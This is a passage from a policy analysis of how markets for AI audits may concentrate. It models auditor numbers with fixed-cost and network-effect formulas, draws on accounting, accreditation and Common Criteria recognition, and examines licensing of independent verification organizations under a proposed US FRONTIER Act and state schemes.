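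AIUC writes the criteria, decides which auditors may use them, and relies on the resulting certification when it insures an agent. It has a reason to keep the criteria strict, because as an insurer it pays if certified agents cause losses, but its certification business also gives it a reason to make the criteria easy enough for many companies to pass. The stronger incentive probably depends on how much of its income comes from each business.

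Governments are also working together on evaluation methods, but they haven't yet settled what an evaluator's report should look like. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers guidance to outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. According to UK AISI, participants at the network's event in Seoul this year thought a report template could be useful but left open how flexible it should be.

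| Criteria | What they cover | Who writes them | Users or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | How much confidence an audit deserves | Brundage and colleagues | Proposed in January 2026 |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators' working conditions | AI Evaluator Forum | Transluce, for its work at OpenAI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Two international standards bodies | Fieldguide and others |
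| SOC 2 | A company's controls over its information systems | AICPA | Service companies in general |
| AIUC-1 | The safety, security and reliability of AI agents | AIUC | KPMG, Harvey, Cursor and others |
| Government network's guidance | How to evaluate advanced AI | Ten-member network | Completed in July 2026 |

Most of these six are complements, so an auditor could follow AEF-1, label the result with an assurance level and use the government network's methods in one audit. The tipping formula applies only to criteria that serve the same purpose, so several standards could each dominate their own part of the work. The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC is an early sign of this. None of the six specifies how dangerous a frontier model may be before a developer must stop, and auditors still rely on each developer's own framework for that.

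### How many auditors the market can support

Fixed costs could reduce the number of audit firms even if their criteria never converge. An auditor needs secure equipment for confidential data, people who can invent new attacks, and tests that it must replace as models improve. It pays for most of this whether it has one client or ten.

Let S be the total yearly spending on audits and m the share of its revenue that an auditor has left after paying the direct costs of each job. F is the fixed cost of each auditor. If N auditors divide the market equally, each has mS/N left to cover its fixed cost, so it breaks even only if mS/N is at least F. The market can therefore support at most

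N = mS/F

equal firms. As an illustration, suppose that developers spend $120 million a year, the margin is 25% and each auditor's fixed cost is $10 million. The auditors together have $30 million to cover fixed costs, which is enough for three firms. Each needs revenue of at least $40 million. If one of them grew to $60 million, the remaining $60 million would be enough for only one competitor.

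A larger market can support more firms, but only if fixed costs don't rise with it. If spending on audits doubled to $240 million, there would be room for six auditors. If competition for clients also led each auditor to double its spending on tests and specialists, there would again be room for only three. The economist John Sutton argued in 1991 that in industries where companies compete through advertising or research, a growing market may lead to bigger budgets instead of more companies. The same could easily happen among auditors that have to keep up with frontier models.

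Most real figures on AI auditors are about staffing. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, or two person-years of work. If a person-year costs $400,000 (an assumption), the job costs $800,000. If each of the six companies in the accord bought five such jobs a year, they would spend a total of $24 million a year. With the same margin and fixed cost as before, N would be 0.6, so this work alone could not support even one auditor.

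Donations can cover fixed costs that revenue doesn't. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, and AVERI lists its donors, though not how much each gives. If donors paid half of each auditor's $10 million fixed cost, the $120 million market could support six auditors instead of three, and the $24 million market could support one. The number of auditors may then depend on how many of them philanthropists want to fund.

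Developers could also pay collectively. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would use voluntary industry fees to finance accredited auditors, including new ones. Much like a donation, this funding would lower the revenue a new auditor needs from its first clients, who may be hard to win without a track record.

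Large accounting firms have another advantage because their other business already pays for their offices, lawyers and much of their staff. PwC has launched an AI assurance service and can offer it to existing clients. Its additional fixed costs may be far lower than a new specialist's, at least for reviewing governance and controls, but it would still have to hire or borrow people who can attack a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors lacking some of the expertise subcontract or form consortia, which would let several small specialists share the cost of a complete audit.

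Common criteria could let the market support more auditors. A firm that checks six developers against six safety frameworks has to learn all six, but with one set of criteria it could reuse most of its tools. Some tools are already shared. UK AISI has released an Engineering Playbook for evaluators, and AVERI's Sean McGregor has published BenchRisk, which assesses the quality of benchmarks. If shared criteria and tools cut the fixed cost from $10 million to $5 million, the illustrative market could support six firms.

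But similar audits also make it easier for developers to choose an auditor on price. If price competition reduced the margin from 25% to 15%, the auditors would have only $18 million left for fixed costs. At $5 million each, that would support three firms, the same number as before the criteria became common. So a single set of criteria could bring in new auditors or only lower the prices of existing ones.

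### What happened in company accounting

Company accounts are the best test of whether shared rules lead to a single auditor. American companies report under rules from the Financial Accounting Standards Board. More than a hundred other countries require international rules from a separate board in London. The rules have converged on two main sets, but network effects don't fully explain this. The US securities regulator requires listed companies to publish audited accounts and recognises the American board's rules, so these companies can't choose another set even if they think it is better.

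The audit market also consolidated, from eight dominant firms in the 1980s to four today: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Two mergers in 1989 reduced the eight to six, another in 1998 left five, and Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its client Enron. KPMG and Ernst & Young (now EY) had also planned to merge, but they gave up in 1998 while competition authorities were examining the deal.

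In January 2008, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the four largest accounting firms audited 98% of American public companies with revenue above $1 billion. Smaller firms audited most of the companies with revenue below $100 million. Large companies often have fewer than four realistic choices, and 82% of those surveyed for the report said they had three at most. One reason is that an auditor may not check its own work, so a firm that has designed a client's financial systems, for example, generally can't audit that client.

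The Accountability Office said smaller firms had difficulty entering the market partly because of their size. A multinational wants an auditor with staff in every country where it operates, and few firms can build such a network for one or two clients. Smaller firms also worried about lawsuits, which could ruin them if a large client failed, and they lacked a reputation with investors, which they couldn't quickly build by spending more.

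No newcomer has replaced Andersen in the more than twenty years since its collapse, which suggests that fixed costs aren't the whole explanation. The market had supported five large firms until then, so it presumably had enough revenue for a fifth. The formula gives only the largest number of firms that can break even, and reputation can keep the actual number lower. Investors trust the auditors that other large companies use, and large companies hire the auditors that investors trust. This is also a network effect, but it depends on the firm's name rather than its criteria.

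No AI auditor yet has a name that everyone who relies on AI audits recognises. METR's name may impress a government's AI institute more than PwC's does, while a hospital board may never have heard of METR. If boards, insurers and governments came to trust the same few names, a new auditor could struggle to win a large developer as a client, even with better tests.

Smaller developers may have more choice of auditors, as smaller companies do in accounting, if they can afford an audit. Desai warns that many couldn't take part if assurance became too expensive, and argues that requirements should match the risks. A start-up that sells one customer-service agent doesn't need an auditor that can run a three-week attack on a frontier developer's internal monitors. Firms such as Schellman and Sensiba can compete for its business without paying for that ability.

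## Mutual recognition and accreditation

A small auditor could compete with famous firms more easily if customers and regulators accepted its reports as readily as theirs. Accreditation gives customers and regulators a reason to do so, because a higher body has checked that the auditor is competent and independent. Under mutual recognition, when one body or country accepts an audit, the others accept it too. Both arrangements help keep many auditors in business, but they also give a lot of power to whoever decides which auditors qualify.

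### Who checks the auditors

*Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes how MHM Advisory became the first firm with Canadian accreditation to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Suppose MHM certifies a Canadian company, and a German hospital is thinking of buying that company's AI service. The hospital has never heard of MHM, but it may still have reason to trust the certificate.

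The Standards Council of Canada has examined MHM, and other accreditors examine the Standards Council. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), until recently the world association of accreditors, describes how it handled such examinations in *Peer Evaluation Activities*. A national accreditor could join IAF's recognition agreement only after a team of evaluators had verified that it met international standards. Regional groups of accreditors did most of these evaluations, according to IAF, which evaluated the groups' procedures. Signatories then treated one another's work as reliable. Germany's accreditor can therefore, in effect, vouch for a Canadian auditor it has never visited. In October 2023, IAF (2023) counted 84 signatories from 93 economies.

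The IAF ran this system for certifiers, and a sister organisation ran one for laboratories. On January 1, 2026, they merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations*, 2026). One recognition agreement will replace their two, according to *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026), published by NATA, an Australian accreditor. BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, calls the new organisation the "single international authority" in its field (*Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*). The system therefore has many competing auditors at the bottom and one organisation at the top. In the EU, the layer between them isn't competitive either, because a 2008 regulation allows each member state only one national accreditor.

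In practice, mutual recognition seems to fall somewhat short of the principle that UKAS, the British accreditor, describes as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". In March, BSI (2026) announced that it was the first certifier in the world with three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, from American, British and Dutch accreditors. If everyone accepted the first, the other two would add little. BSI presumably expects some customers to prefer a certificate backed by an accreditor they know.

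Recognition also has two meanings. In the terms IAF used, certificates are "equally reliable" if the certifiers follow the same standard for their own work, and "equivalent" if the organisations they certify meet the same standard. Suppose auditor P tests a hospital's AI model against known attacks, while auditor Q invents new ones. Both could be competent and independent, making their reports equally reliable, but the reports wouldn't be equivalent because the tests differ. Accreditation can assure the hospital that P did its tests properly, but it can't make them equivalent to Q's.

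### How recognition changes the tipping condition

In the earlier example, six developers choose between criteria A and B, and B's better tests are worth q to each of them. Each other user of the same criteria adds b. Now suppose that relying parties partly accept audits under the other criteria, so that a share r of the network benefit crosses over. A developer that chooses A gets

b × (other users of A + r × other users of B)

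and one that chooses B gets

b × (other users of B + r × other users of A) + q.

Subtracting the network benefit of B from that of A shows that a developer chooses A if

b × (1 − r) × (other users of A − other users of B) > q.

Recognition reduces A's lead but does not change B's advantage in quality. The table gives the left side of the condition for b = 1 and the developer's choice for q = 2.

| A's lead | No recognition (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
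|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1: chooses B | 0.5: chooses B | 0.3: chooses B |
| 3 | 3: chooses A | 1.5: chooses B | 0.9: chooses B |
| 5 | 5: chooses A | 2.5: chooses A | 1.5: chooses B |

Half recognition (r = 0.5) stops a lead of three from tipping the market, but stopping a lead of five requires r above 0.6. At r = 0.7, six developers stuck with A could switch to B one at a time. The first to switch would get 5.5 (3.5 from the five developers still with A and 2 from B's quality), compared with 5 for staying. The others would then have even more reason to follow.

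In that case all six end up with B. Recognition has made quality outweigh the number of users, but it hasn't produced variety. Variety lasts if developers want different things. Suppose four of them prefer A and two prefer B, each by 2. Without recognition, each B user would gain by switching to A, since A's lead is worth 3 to them. With r = 0.5 the lead is worth only 1.5, so they stay with B.

The same example shows how much power comes with setting r. If the body that runs the recognition agreement stopped recognising B, r would fall to zero and B's two users would switch to A, even though nobody had banned B or criticised its tests.

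### A federation without a court

Nozick's evenly matched protection agencies keep their own clients and prices but accept a common court, and he counts them as one system. Accreditors look similar, since each keeps its own territory or customers but follows common rules. The benefits of membership give them reason to comply even without the threat of punishment, which they also face. *International Recognition*, from the Inter-American accreditors' group IAAC, explains that a regional group that loses recognition can't take part in the international system.

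However, Nozick's court decides cases, and its verdicts bind both agencies. An accreditor has a monopoly over who may audit, but not over verdicts. It can investigate complaints about an auditor's work, but P and Q could both stay accredited and still disagree about the same model. That seems better for AI than his federation would be, because a wrong verdict by one auditor doesn't bind the rest, though this is less reassuring if the membership rules themselves are wrong.

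### Recognising security certificates

Since the late 1990s, governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) have accepted one another's security certificates for computer products. The maker of a firewall, for example, pays a laboratory to test it against a set of requirements. A national certification scheme then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The certificate may give an Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, but not necessarily that the product is more secure.

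Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) records 36 members by August 2025. Half only accept certificates and half can also issue them, judging by the list in Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* and the countries that have joined since. There were 18 issuing schemes in both January 2019 and March 2023. Recognition hasn't led to one certifier, but it has let some countries stop running their own certification schemes. Britain still accepts certificates from abroad but stopped issuing them in 2019, because its cybersecurity agency saw little demand for them and thought that testing individual products mattered less than it used to. New Zealand also stopped issuing certificates, while Poland and Qatar started.

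Under the rules in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, what the members recognise depends largely on whether the laboratory used a collaborative protection profile. Governments, makers and laboratories write these profiles together, and each one sets out security requirements for one type of product.

| Certificate | What other members recognise |
|---|---|
| Based on a collaborative profile | The profile's requirements, up to EAL4 |
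| No such profile, EAL1 or EAL2 | The full certificate |
| No such profile, EAL3 or higher | Only as much as an EAL2 certificate |

Before these rules, members recognised certificates up to EAL4 even without a common profile. They agreed on the new approach in Paris in September 2012. According to CCRA (2012), all of them expected common profiles to make results more repeatable and comparable, but two objected to the EAL2 limit. That expectation about common profiles is reasonable, because two laboratories can both examine a product at EAL4 and still check different things, so a foreign government can't know from the level alone what it is accepting.

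The limit also disadvantages anyone with an unusual product. atsec (2012), which has testing laboratories and so an interest in selling deeper evaluations, pointed out that governments needing more than EAL2 could no longer share the cost with other members unless a profile existed. It quoted a colleague's remark that a maker might lack a profile as "a consequence of their own innovation". A year later, atsec (2013) found that none of the 119 profiles on the arrangement's website was collaborative. It blamed weak oversight of national schemes and laboratories, and vague rules about the technical competence they needed. If that was right, the members had used common tests to try to solve a problem that came partly from differences between testers.

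Collaborative profiles were slow to arrive. A working group for databases, led by Sweden and Germany, published its essential requirements in October 2016 and the finished profile in June 2020. At that pace, a profile for testing AI agents would describe models no longer in use. The arrangement also leaves certificates on its main list for five years, whereas Brundage and colleagues think an AI audit can become misleading within weeks. An AI version would have to recognise auditors and methods more readily than finished results, and would need a way to credit tests that are too new to have a profile. Otherwise, other countries would recognise P's tests for known attacks but not Q's tests for new ones.

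### When two systems of recognition overlap

The Common Criteria system is now changing in Europe, where an EU scheme has replaced the national ones. CSEC's *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025) sets out Sweden's procedure. National certification bodies in the EU may not issue new certificates after February 27, 2026, and private certifiers take over. But the CCRA requires a government body to carry out or supervise certification. So a private Swedish certifier that wants worldwide recognition has to get through several stages:

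1. Sweden's national accreditor accredits it.
2. For certificates at the EU's "high" level, the national cybersecurity authority also authorises it.
3. CSEC, the Swedish member of the CCRA, examines its methods and staff and grants it a licence.
4. CSEC approves each certificate before it can carry the CCRA mark.

If CSEC refuses the mark, the certificate still counts in the EU. The change should bring more certifying firms into the market, since any number of private bodies can apply to do work that one public body used to do. It also adds oversight of those firms. This is roughly what we would expect from the tipping condition, because firms can compete within a system of recognition only if somebody makes sure that they all deserve to be recognized.

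### Recognition for AI auditors

AI has the beginnings of such a chain. In July, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for certifiers of management systems. According to the Serbian standards institute's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (ISS, 2025), accreditors can use it as their criteria, and so can certifiers that assess one another. The American accreditor ANAB already uses it to accredit certifiers (*ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*).

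This makes recognition easiest for the kind of audit that reveals least about a frontier model. Certifiers under ISO/IEC 42006 check how a company manages AI, so they can meet every requirement of the standard without having tried to break a model's safeguards. METR and Apollo Research mostly do other work, so the accreditation standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, might suit them better. But it requires laboratories to show that their methods are valid, which would be hard for METR to do for its time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol, because that test gave no robust result.

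The EU's AI Act provides a stronger form of recognition because it has legal force. A member state can designate a "notified body" to assess certain high-risk AI systems, after checking that it is competent and independent. If neither the European Commission nor another member state objects, the body's certificates are valid throughout the EU. Bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU can also qualify. The British certifier BSI has applied for designation, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification*.

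Notified bodies will mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Developers of most other high-risk systems assess their own systems, and the rules for general-purpose models don't rely on notified bodies. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

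One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards weren't ready. European standards organisations write these at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Developers may use other methods, but they must prove that those are good enough. In the tipping condition, the presumption gives the official standard a bonus that recognition doesn't shrink. Suppose A is the harmonised standard and the presumption is worth 1. With r = 0.5, A's lead of three is worth 1.5, which is less than B's advantage of 2. The bonus raises A's total to 2.5, so the market tips after all.

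Governments cooperate more loosely on frontier models. The international network of AI institutes has run joint tests since November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean experts led a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025, members moved on to testing AI agents. These exercises don't oblige any member to accept another's findings, but they are probably a necessary step towards mutual recognition, because a government would be rash to rely on a foreign institute's test if its own staff might get a different score from the same model.

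### The case for a body that oversees auditors

Several proposals would create an overseer specifically for AI audits. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that today's many inconsistent standards are harmful because they divide effort and soon go out of date. For example, in less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, then the ability to read images, and then the ability to make them. People also use models in ways their auditors never considered. When models could only produce text, no internal audit tested what would happen if somebody linked several copies into an agent that could carry out plans, as the makers of AutoGPT did in 2023.

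Fixed tests are also weak because developers may see them. Manheim and colleagues mention that OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. They conclude that AI needs a permanent board to keep audit standards current, as independent bodies do in aviation, nuclear power, accounting and medicines. The board would examine how companies develop models and their safety culture, as well as the finished product.

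This board would centralise responsibility for audit criteria while allowing the criteria to vary. Manheim and colleagues want different methods for different models and uses, and they prefer giving auditors power to giving them a fixed procedure. They acknowledge that the proposal could fail in ways seen in the medicines industry, where companies have influenced their regulators and differing national rules have caused needless duplication, which has burdened poorer countries most.

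Mueller and Yoo see the variety of standards more favourably. They argue that competing voluntary standards let people try several at once and learn which works best, though they accept that industry may capture the process. The disagreement depends largely on how fast people can learn whether a standard works. If an agent standard misses a common kind of data leak, customers and insurers may find out within months. A standard for catastrophic risks could be inadequate for years before anyone noticed, and the first evidence might be a catastrophe. The case for a board is therefore stronger for frontier models than for ordinary business agents.

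Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that overseeing bodies regularly assess auditors' competence, keep public registers, investigate complaints and publish disciplinary results. Auditors would also carry professional insurance once the market offered it. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, the researcher Deborah Raji proposes an independent board that would both certify auditors and set audit standards. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, add a government mandate, which would give professional auditors guaranteed work and official supervision.

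Raji's design would give one board two kinds of dominance, since it would both accredit auditors and write the criteria. In accounting these powers are partly separate, and in the Common Criteria system governments control both. A combined board could respond faster to a new danger, but an auditor that thought the board's tests were poor would have to say so to the people who could remove its certificate.

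Audit firms are calling for rules too. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of assessors' work. She questions whether a firm that helped design a company's controls can judge them objectively. Her point is fair, but it also favours firms like Schellman that specialise in assessments over consulting firms that might both design and assess controls. A-LIGN, another firm that would profit, published its commentary in Federal News Network under a headline calling for "rules for people like me". Because these firms have an interest in the outcome, somebody else should probably write the rules, particularly those on which qualifications count. An assessment firm might ask for experience of examining internal controls, while METR might ask for experience of testing frontier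 models.

### Could such a body shut out newcomers?

Cowen and Sutter's network of protection agencies kept out a new agency, Young Guns, by refusing to arbitrate with it. An oversight body could exclude an auditor in much the same way by refusing accreditation, and it wouldn't need to detect secret deals because anyone could check the public register. The main difference is that the oversight body need not compete with the auditors it excludes. A board run by the largest audit firms would have the same motive to refuse a new auditor as the network had to refuse Young Guns, but an accreditor that sells no audits would gain little by protecting those firms.

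Even a fair accreditation body can keep newcomers out by making entry expensive. In the earlier illustration, $30 million a year covered the fixed costs of three auditors, at $10 million each. If accreditation paperwork, reviews and insurance added $2 million per firm, the same sum would cover only two. The effect would be worst for small specialists, since a large accounting firm can spread the expense over far more work.

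A newcomer may also need experience to get accredited but be unable to get that experience without accreditation. Under Sweden's procedure, a private certifier must submit the certificate and reports from a pilot certification, so it must first find a client willing to take part. Provisional accreditation, such as Sensiba's for AIUC-1, makes this easier. CSEC lets applicants comment before it decides on a licence and certifiers appeal if it refuses to approve a certificate.

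Mutual recognition can protect a new auditor from a hostile accreditor. If one country's accreditor unfairly rejected the auditor, it might qualify in another country and return with a certificate that the first had agreed to accept. This works only while accreditors differ in their judgment. If they all used the same overly narrow definition of competence, a good auditor would be refused everywhere. It could still sell its reports to any hospital or insurer that trusted it, unless the law required an accredited auditor.

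## Government licensing, exclusion and compensation

If the law requires a licensed auditor, an auditor without a licence can't win a developer's business with better tests or a lower price, because its report doesn't satisfy the developer's legal duty. Legislators can therefore create a single gatekeeper even when many auditors compete and none dominates. American lawmakers have proposed several such schemes for AI, and Connecticut has adopted one.

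### Private regulators with a public licence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets, in which a government decides which results it wants, licenses private regulators and makes companies buy oversight from one of them. For example, the government might limit how often a model may help someone build a weapon, and let the private regulators compete to find the best way of checking. Hadfield and Clark think officials lack the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules, but they don't trust the industry to regulate itself.

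Dean Ball, a policy writer, calls a similar idea private governance. In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, Ball argues that nobody yet knows how to evaluate AI systems properly, so the first rules will probably be wrong. A state can imprison people and seize their property, which is a good reason to make it slow and predictable. Private bodies lack those powers, so they can safely experiment. Ball adds that they needn't be monopolies, since several could share the work or compete for it. Under Ball's 2025 framework, certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

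This freedom to experiment is harder to defend once the law makes developers hire a private regulator. A regulator still can't imprison anyone, but the state will punish a developer that refuses to deal with one. The state then has to decide which private bodies deserve that backing, so it controls who can enter the market.

Ball compares much of today's AI policy to a debate about environmental permits among settlers on their way to Mars, who don't yet know how they will produce food and water. One reader replied that permits would quickly become urgent if somebody planned to pour toxic chemicals into the water supply. That is a good answer for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show that officials would write better rules than private bodies.

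The nonprofit Fathom, which Ball joined as a consultant, turned the idea into model legislation, in which the private regulators are called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom says it developed and champions this model, and it takes no donations from corporations, including AI companies. AI Frontiers mainly objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own IVOs. The alternative proposed in AI Frontiers, compulsory liability insurance, would also need someone to decide which audits count, but each insurer could decide for itself.

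### Two audits under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four co-sponsors. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

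The two sponsors released an earlier draft in June that already included IVOs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They then collected comments for seven weeks and sharpened the audit rules, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, Brundage's nonprofit, had worried about the June draft but praised the new version's "strong auditing provisions" in another statement on that site.

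The bill applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with stricter requirements for larger developers. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Large developers would need a compliance audit every year, and very large ones would also have to hire an IVO.

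The compliance auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Any outside organisation may do this if it can show competence and experience working with experts in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor doesn't need a licence, so an accounting firm could qualify by contracting technical experts.

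Only a licensed IVO may judge whether the framework and the developer's precautions are adequate. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test once a year whether its model can help with biological weapons. A compliance auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test, but the IVO has to decide whether one test a year is enough.

Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If auditor P puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model passes. If auditor Q puts it at 3%, the expected damage is $30 billion and the model fails. Auditors can therefore apply the same legal definition and reach different verdicts.

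An IVO must send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the plan is good enough. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model for up to 45 days at first, and later for renewable periods of 90 days.

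The bill doesn't require developers to carry out an IVO's recommendations, though later regulations might. IVOs resemble expert witnesses more than Nozick's protection agencies, because the Secretary makes the binding decision. The government can also order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings. If P approved a model, Q might be assigned to repeat P's work, but the bill has no rule for choosing between them.

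### How an IVO gets and loses its licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date and who will do the work. P could propose a large collection of known attacks, and Q could propose three weeks of attacks by specialists. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for every assessment, so the plans could differ only in what they include beyond those requirements.

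To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses have acceptable safeguards. No auditor could meet that requirement if it were taken literally, because even the two highest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, which are still out of reach, wouldn't guarantee that a model was safe. An Under Secretary would probably accept less, but how much less would be both a political and a technical choice.

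The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from the plan so far that it can't do its job properly;
- it is no longer independent of the AI industry;
- models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it identified the problem and the developer failed to follow adequate advice;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete; or
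- it breaks its other duties under the law.

These rules let auditors start with different tests but may push them towards the same ones. If Q's specialists found a weakness that P's tests couldn't detect, the Under Secretary might consider P's methods obsolete, and P could protect its licence by copying Q. New applicants would have reason to imitate a plan that the Under Secretary had already approved, much as the new agency in Childs's story copies the state's trials. The bill doesn't require IVOs to publish their plans, but developers must publish their IVOs' reports with sensitive details removed, and those reports describe the methods.

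Convergence would be welcome if Q's tests were better. But a cautious IVO might prefer familiar tests to promising new ones, because it could lose its licence if it tried an unusual method and missed a danger. If it missed the danger using the same method as everyone else, it might at least hope that the Under Secretary would blame the method.

### The market for licences

The bill sets no limit on the number of IVOs, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be more than one. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that has room for a client. If no others qualified during that year, every very large developer would have to hire the same firm or break the law. Each developer needs only one IVO, so if six developers were large enough to have this duty, six IVOs could have one client each. Any others would need income from extra assessments or other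 work.

Specialists could still take part without a licence, because an IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment. The IVO stays responsible for the whole report, and the subcontractor must meet the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A small group that excelled at testing for biological risks could work for several IVOs, but its mistakes would then appear in several supposedly separate assessments.

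A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. People who lost only property couldn't sue it. Even in cases of death or injury, an IVO that had followed the law and official guidance couldn't lose. Immunity should encourage new IVOs, since fear of ruinous lawsuits has kept smaller accounting firms away from large clients. But it also removes one reason to be careful, so careful auditing would depend more on the threat of losing the licence.

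Compliance auditors without a licence get no such protection. A licence therefore has some value even for work that doesn't require one, because insurers and investors may prefer to back a firm that victims can't sue.

The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs were licensed, whether they could meet demand and what kept others from entering. It could recommend changes but couldn't make them. The same four firms still dominated accounting after its 2008 report on the industry. The yearly report would be useful mainly because Congress would learn of a shortage of IVOs early, while changing the licensing rules might still help.

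The table separates the effects of the main provisions. An empty cell means that a provision has little direct effect.

| Provision | Number of audit firms | Audit criteria | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any competent outsider may audit compliance | More | Each developer's own framework | None |
| Only an IVO may judge adequacy | Fewer | | One |
| Each IVO proposes its own tests | More | Several, at least at first | |
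| Minimum requirements for assessments | | More similar | One |
| Revocation for obsolete methods | Fewer | More similar | One |
| Immunity for IVOs | More | | Makes its licence more valuable |
| Yearly report on the market | Possibly more | | |
| Override of state audit rules | | Fewer | One instead of several |

### One federal list or several state lists

The last provision in the table would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers where catastrophic risks are involved. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the provision's targets. All three laws already exist, so courts might have to decide what "new" means, but the summary leaves little doubt that the provision is meant to cover them. The June draft would have overridden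 state law for three years. The July version covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

The sponsors want "a uniform national standard", according to the announcement on Capitol Releases, by which they mean one set of legal duties. Auditors could meet those duties with different tests, so the bill would standardise who may judge a developer before it standardised the tests they use.

The override could also leave developers with only the compliance audit, which takes their own frameworks as given. If no auditor qualified for a licence, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin, but states still couldn't require a similar review of their own. Congress could avoid this by delaying the override of state reviews until IVOs were operating.

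States could still set conditions on the AI systems they buy. Illinois, for example, could act as a customer and ask for an additional audit before its hospitals used a model. Large states buy enough software to keep a second set of criteria in use this way, though perhaps not for risks that no single customer feels responsible for.

States have tried different versions of the IVO model themselves. AI Frontiers describes three of them, which the table compares with the federal bill.

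| Measure | Status in 2026 | Who approves auditors | What the audit does for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July | Under Secretary of Commerce | Fulfils a legal duty |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law since spring | Consumer-protection department | Helps it in court |
| California's SB 813 | Failed | Attorney general | Would have shielded it from some lawsuits |
| Virginia's study | A state commission is to study the model | | |

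Connecticut's department may approve up to five IVOs. That is enough for real competition, and a small department can probably supervise five organisations better than twenty. But if five were already in place, a sixth applicant, however good, would have to wait until one left, and the approved IVOs would face no new competitors until then.

The exclusion is also milder in that a Connecticut company that never hires an IVO loses an advantage in court but can presumably still offer another auditor's report as evidence that it was careful. Under SB 813, a company would have had to meet the standards of an accredited organisation to earn the shield, so a report from any other auditor would have been much less useful. The proposed federal duty is stricter than either, because a very large developer without an IVO could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

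If more states copied Connecticut, an IVO might need approval from each state. The states could avoid this by recognising one another's decisions. The federal bill might not affect such schemes if they were voluntary, because it forbids states to impose duties on developers but not to reward them.

### Permission before or after

Nozick's dominant agency gets its monopoly from its own strength, but the Under Secretary's position would rest entirely on a statute. If Congress repealed that statute, developers could immediately ignore the list of approved IVOs. Such a gatekeeper is therefore no evidence that a market for audits tends towards a single gatekeeper on its own.

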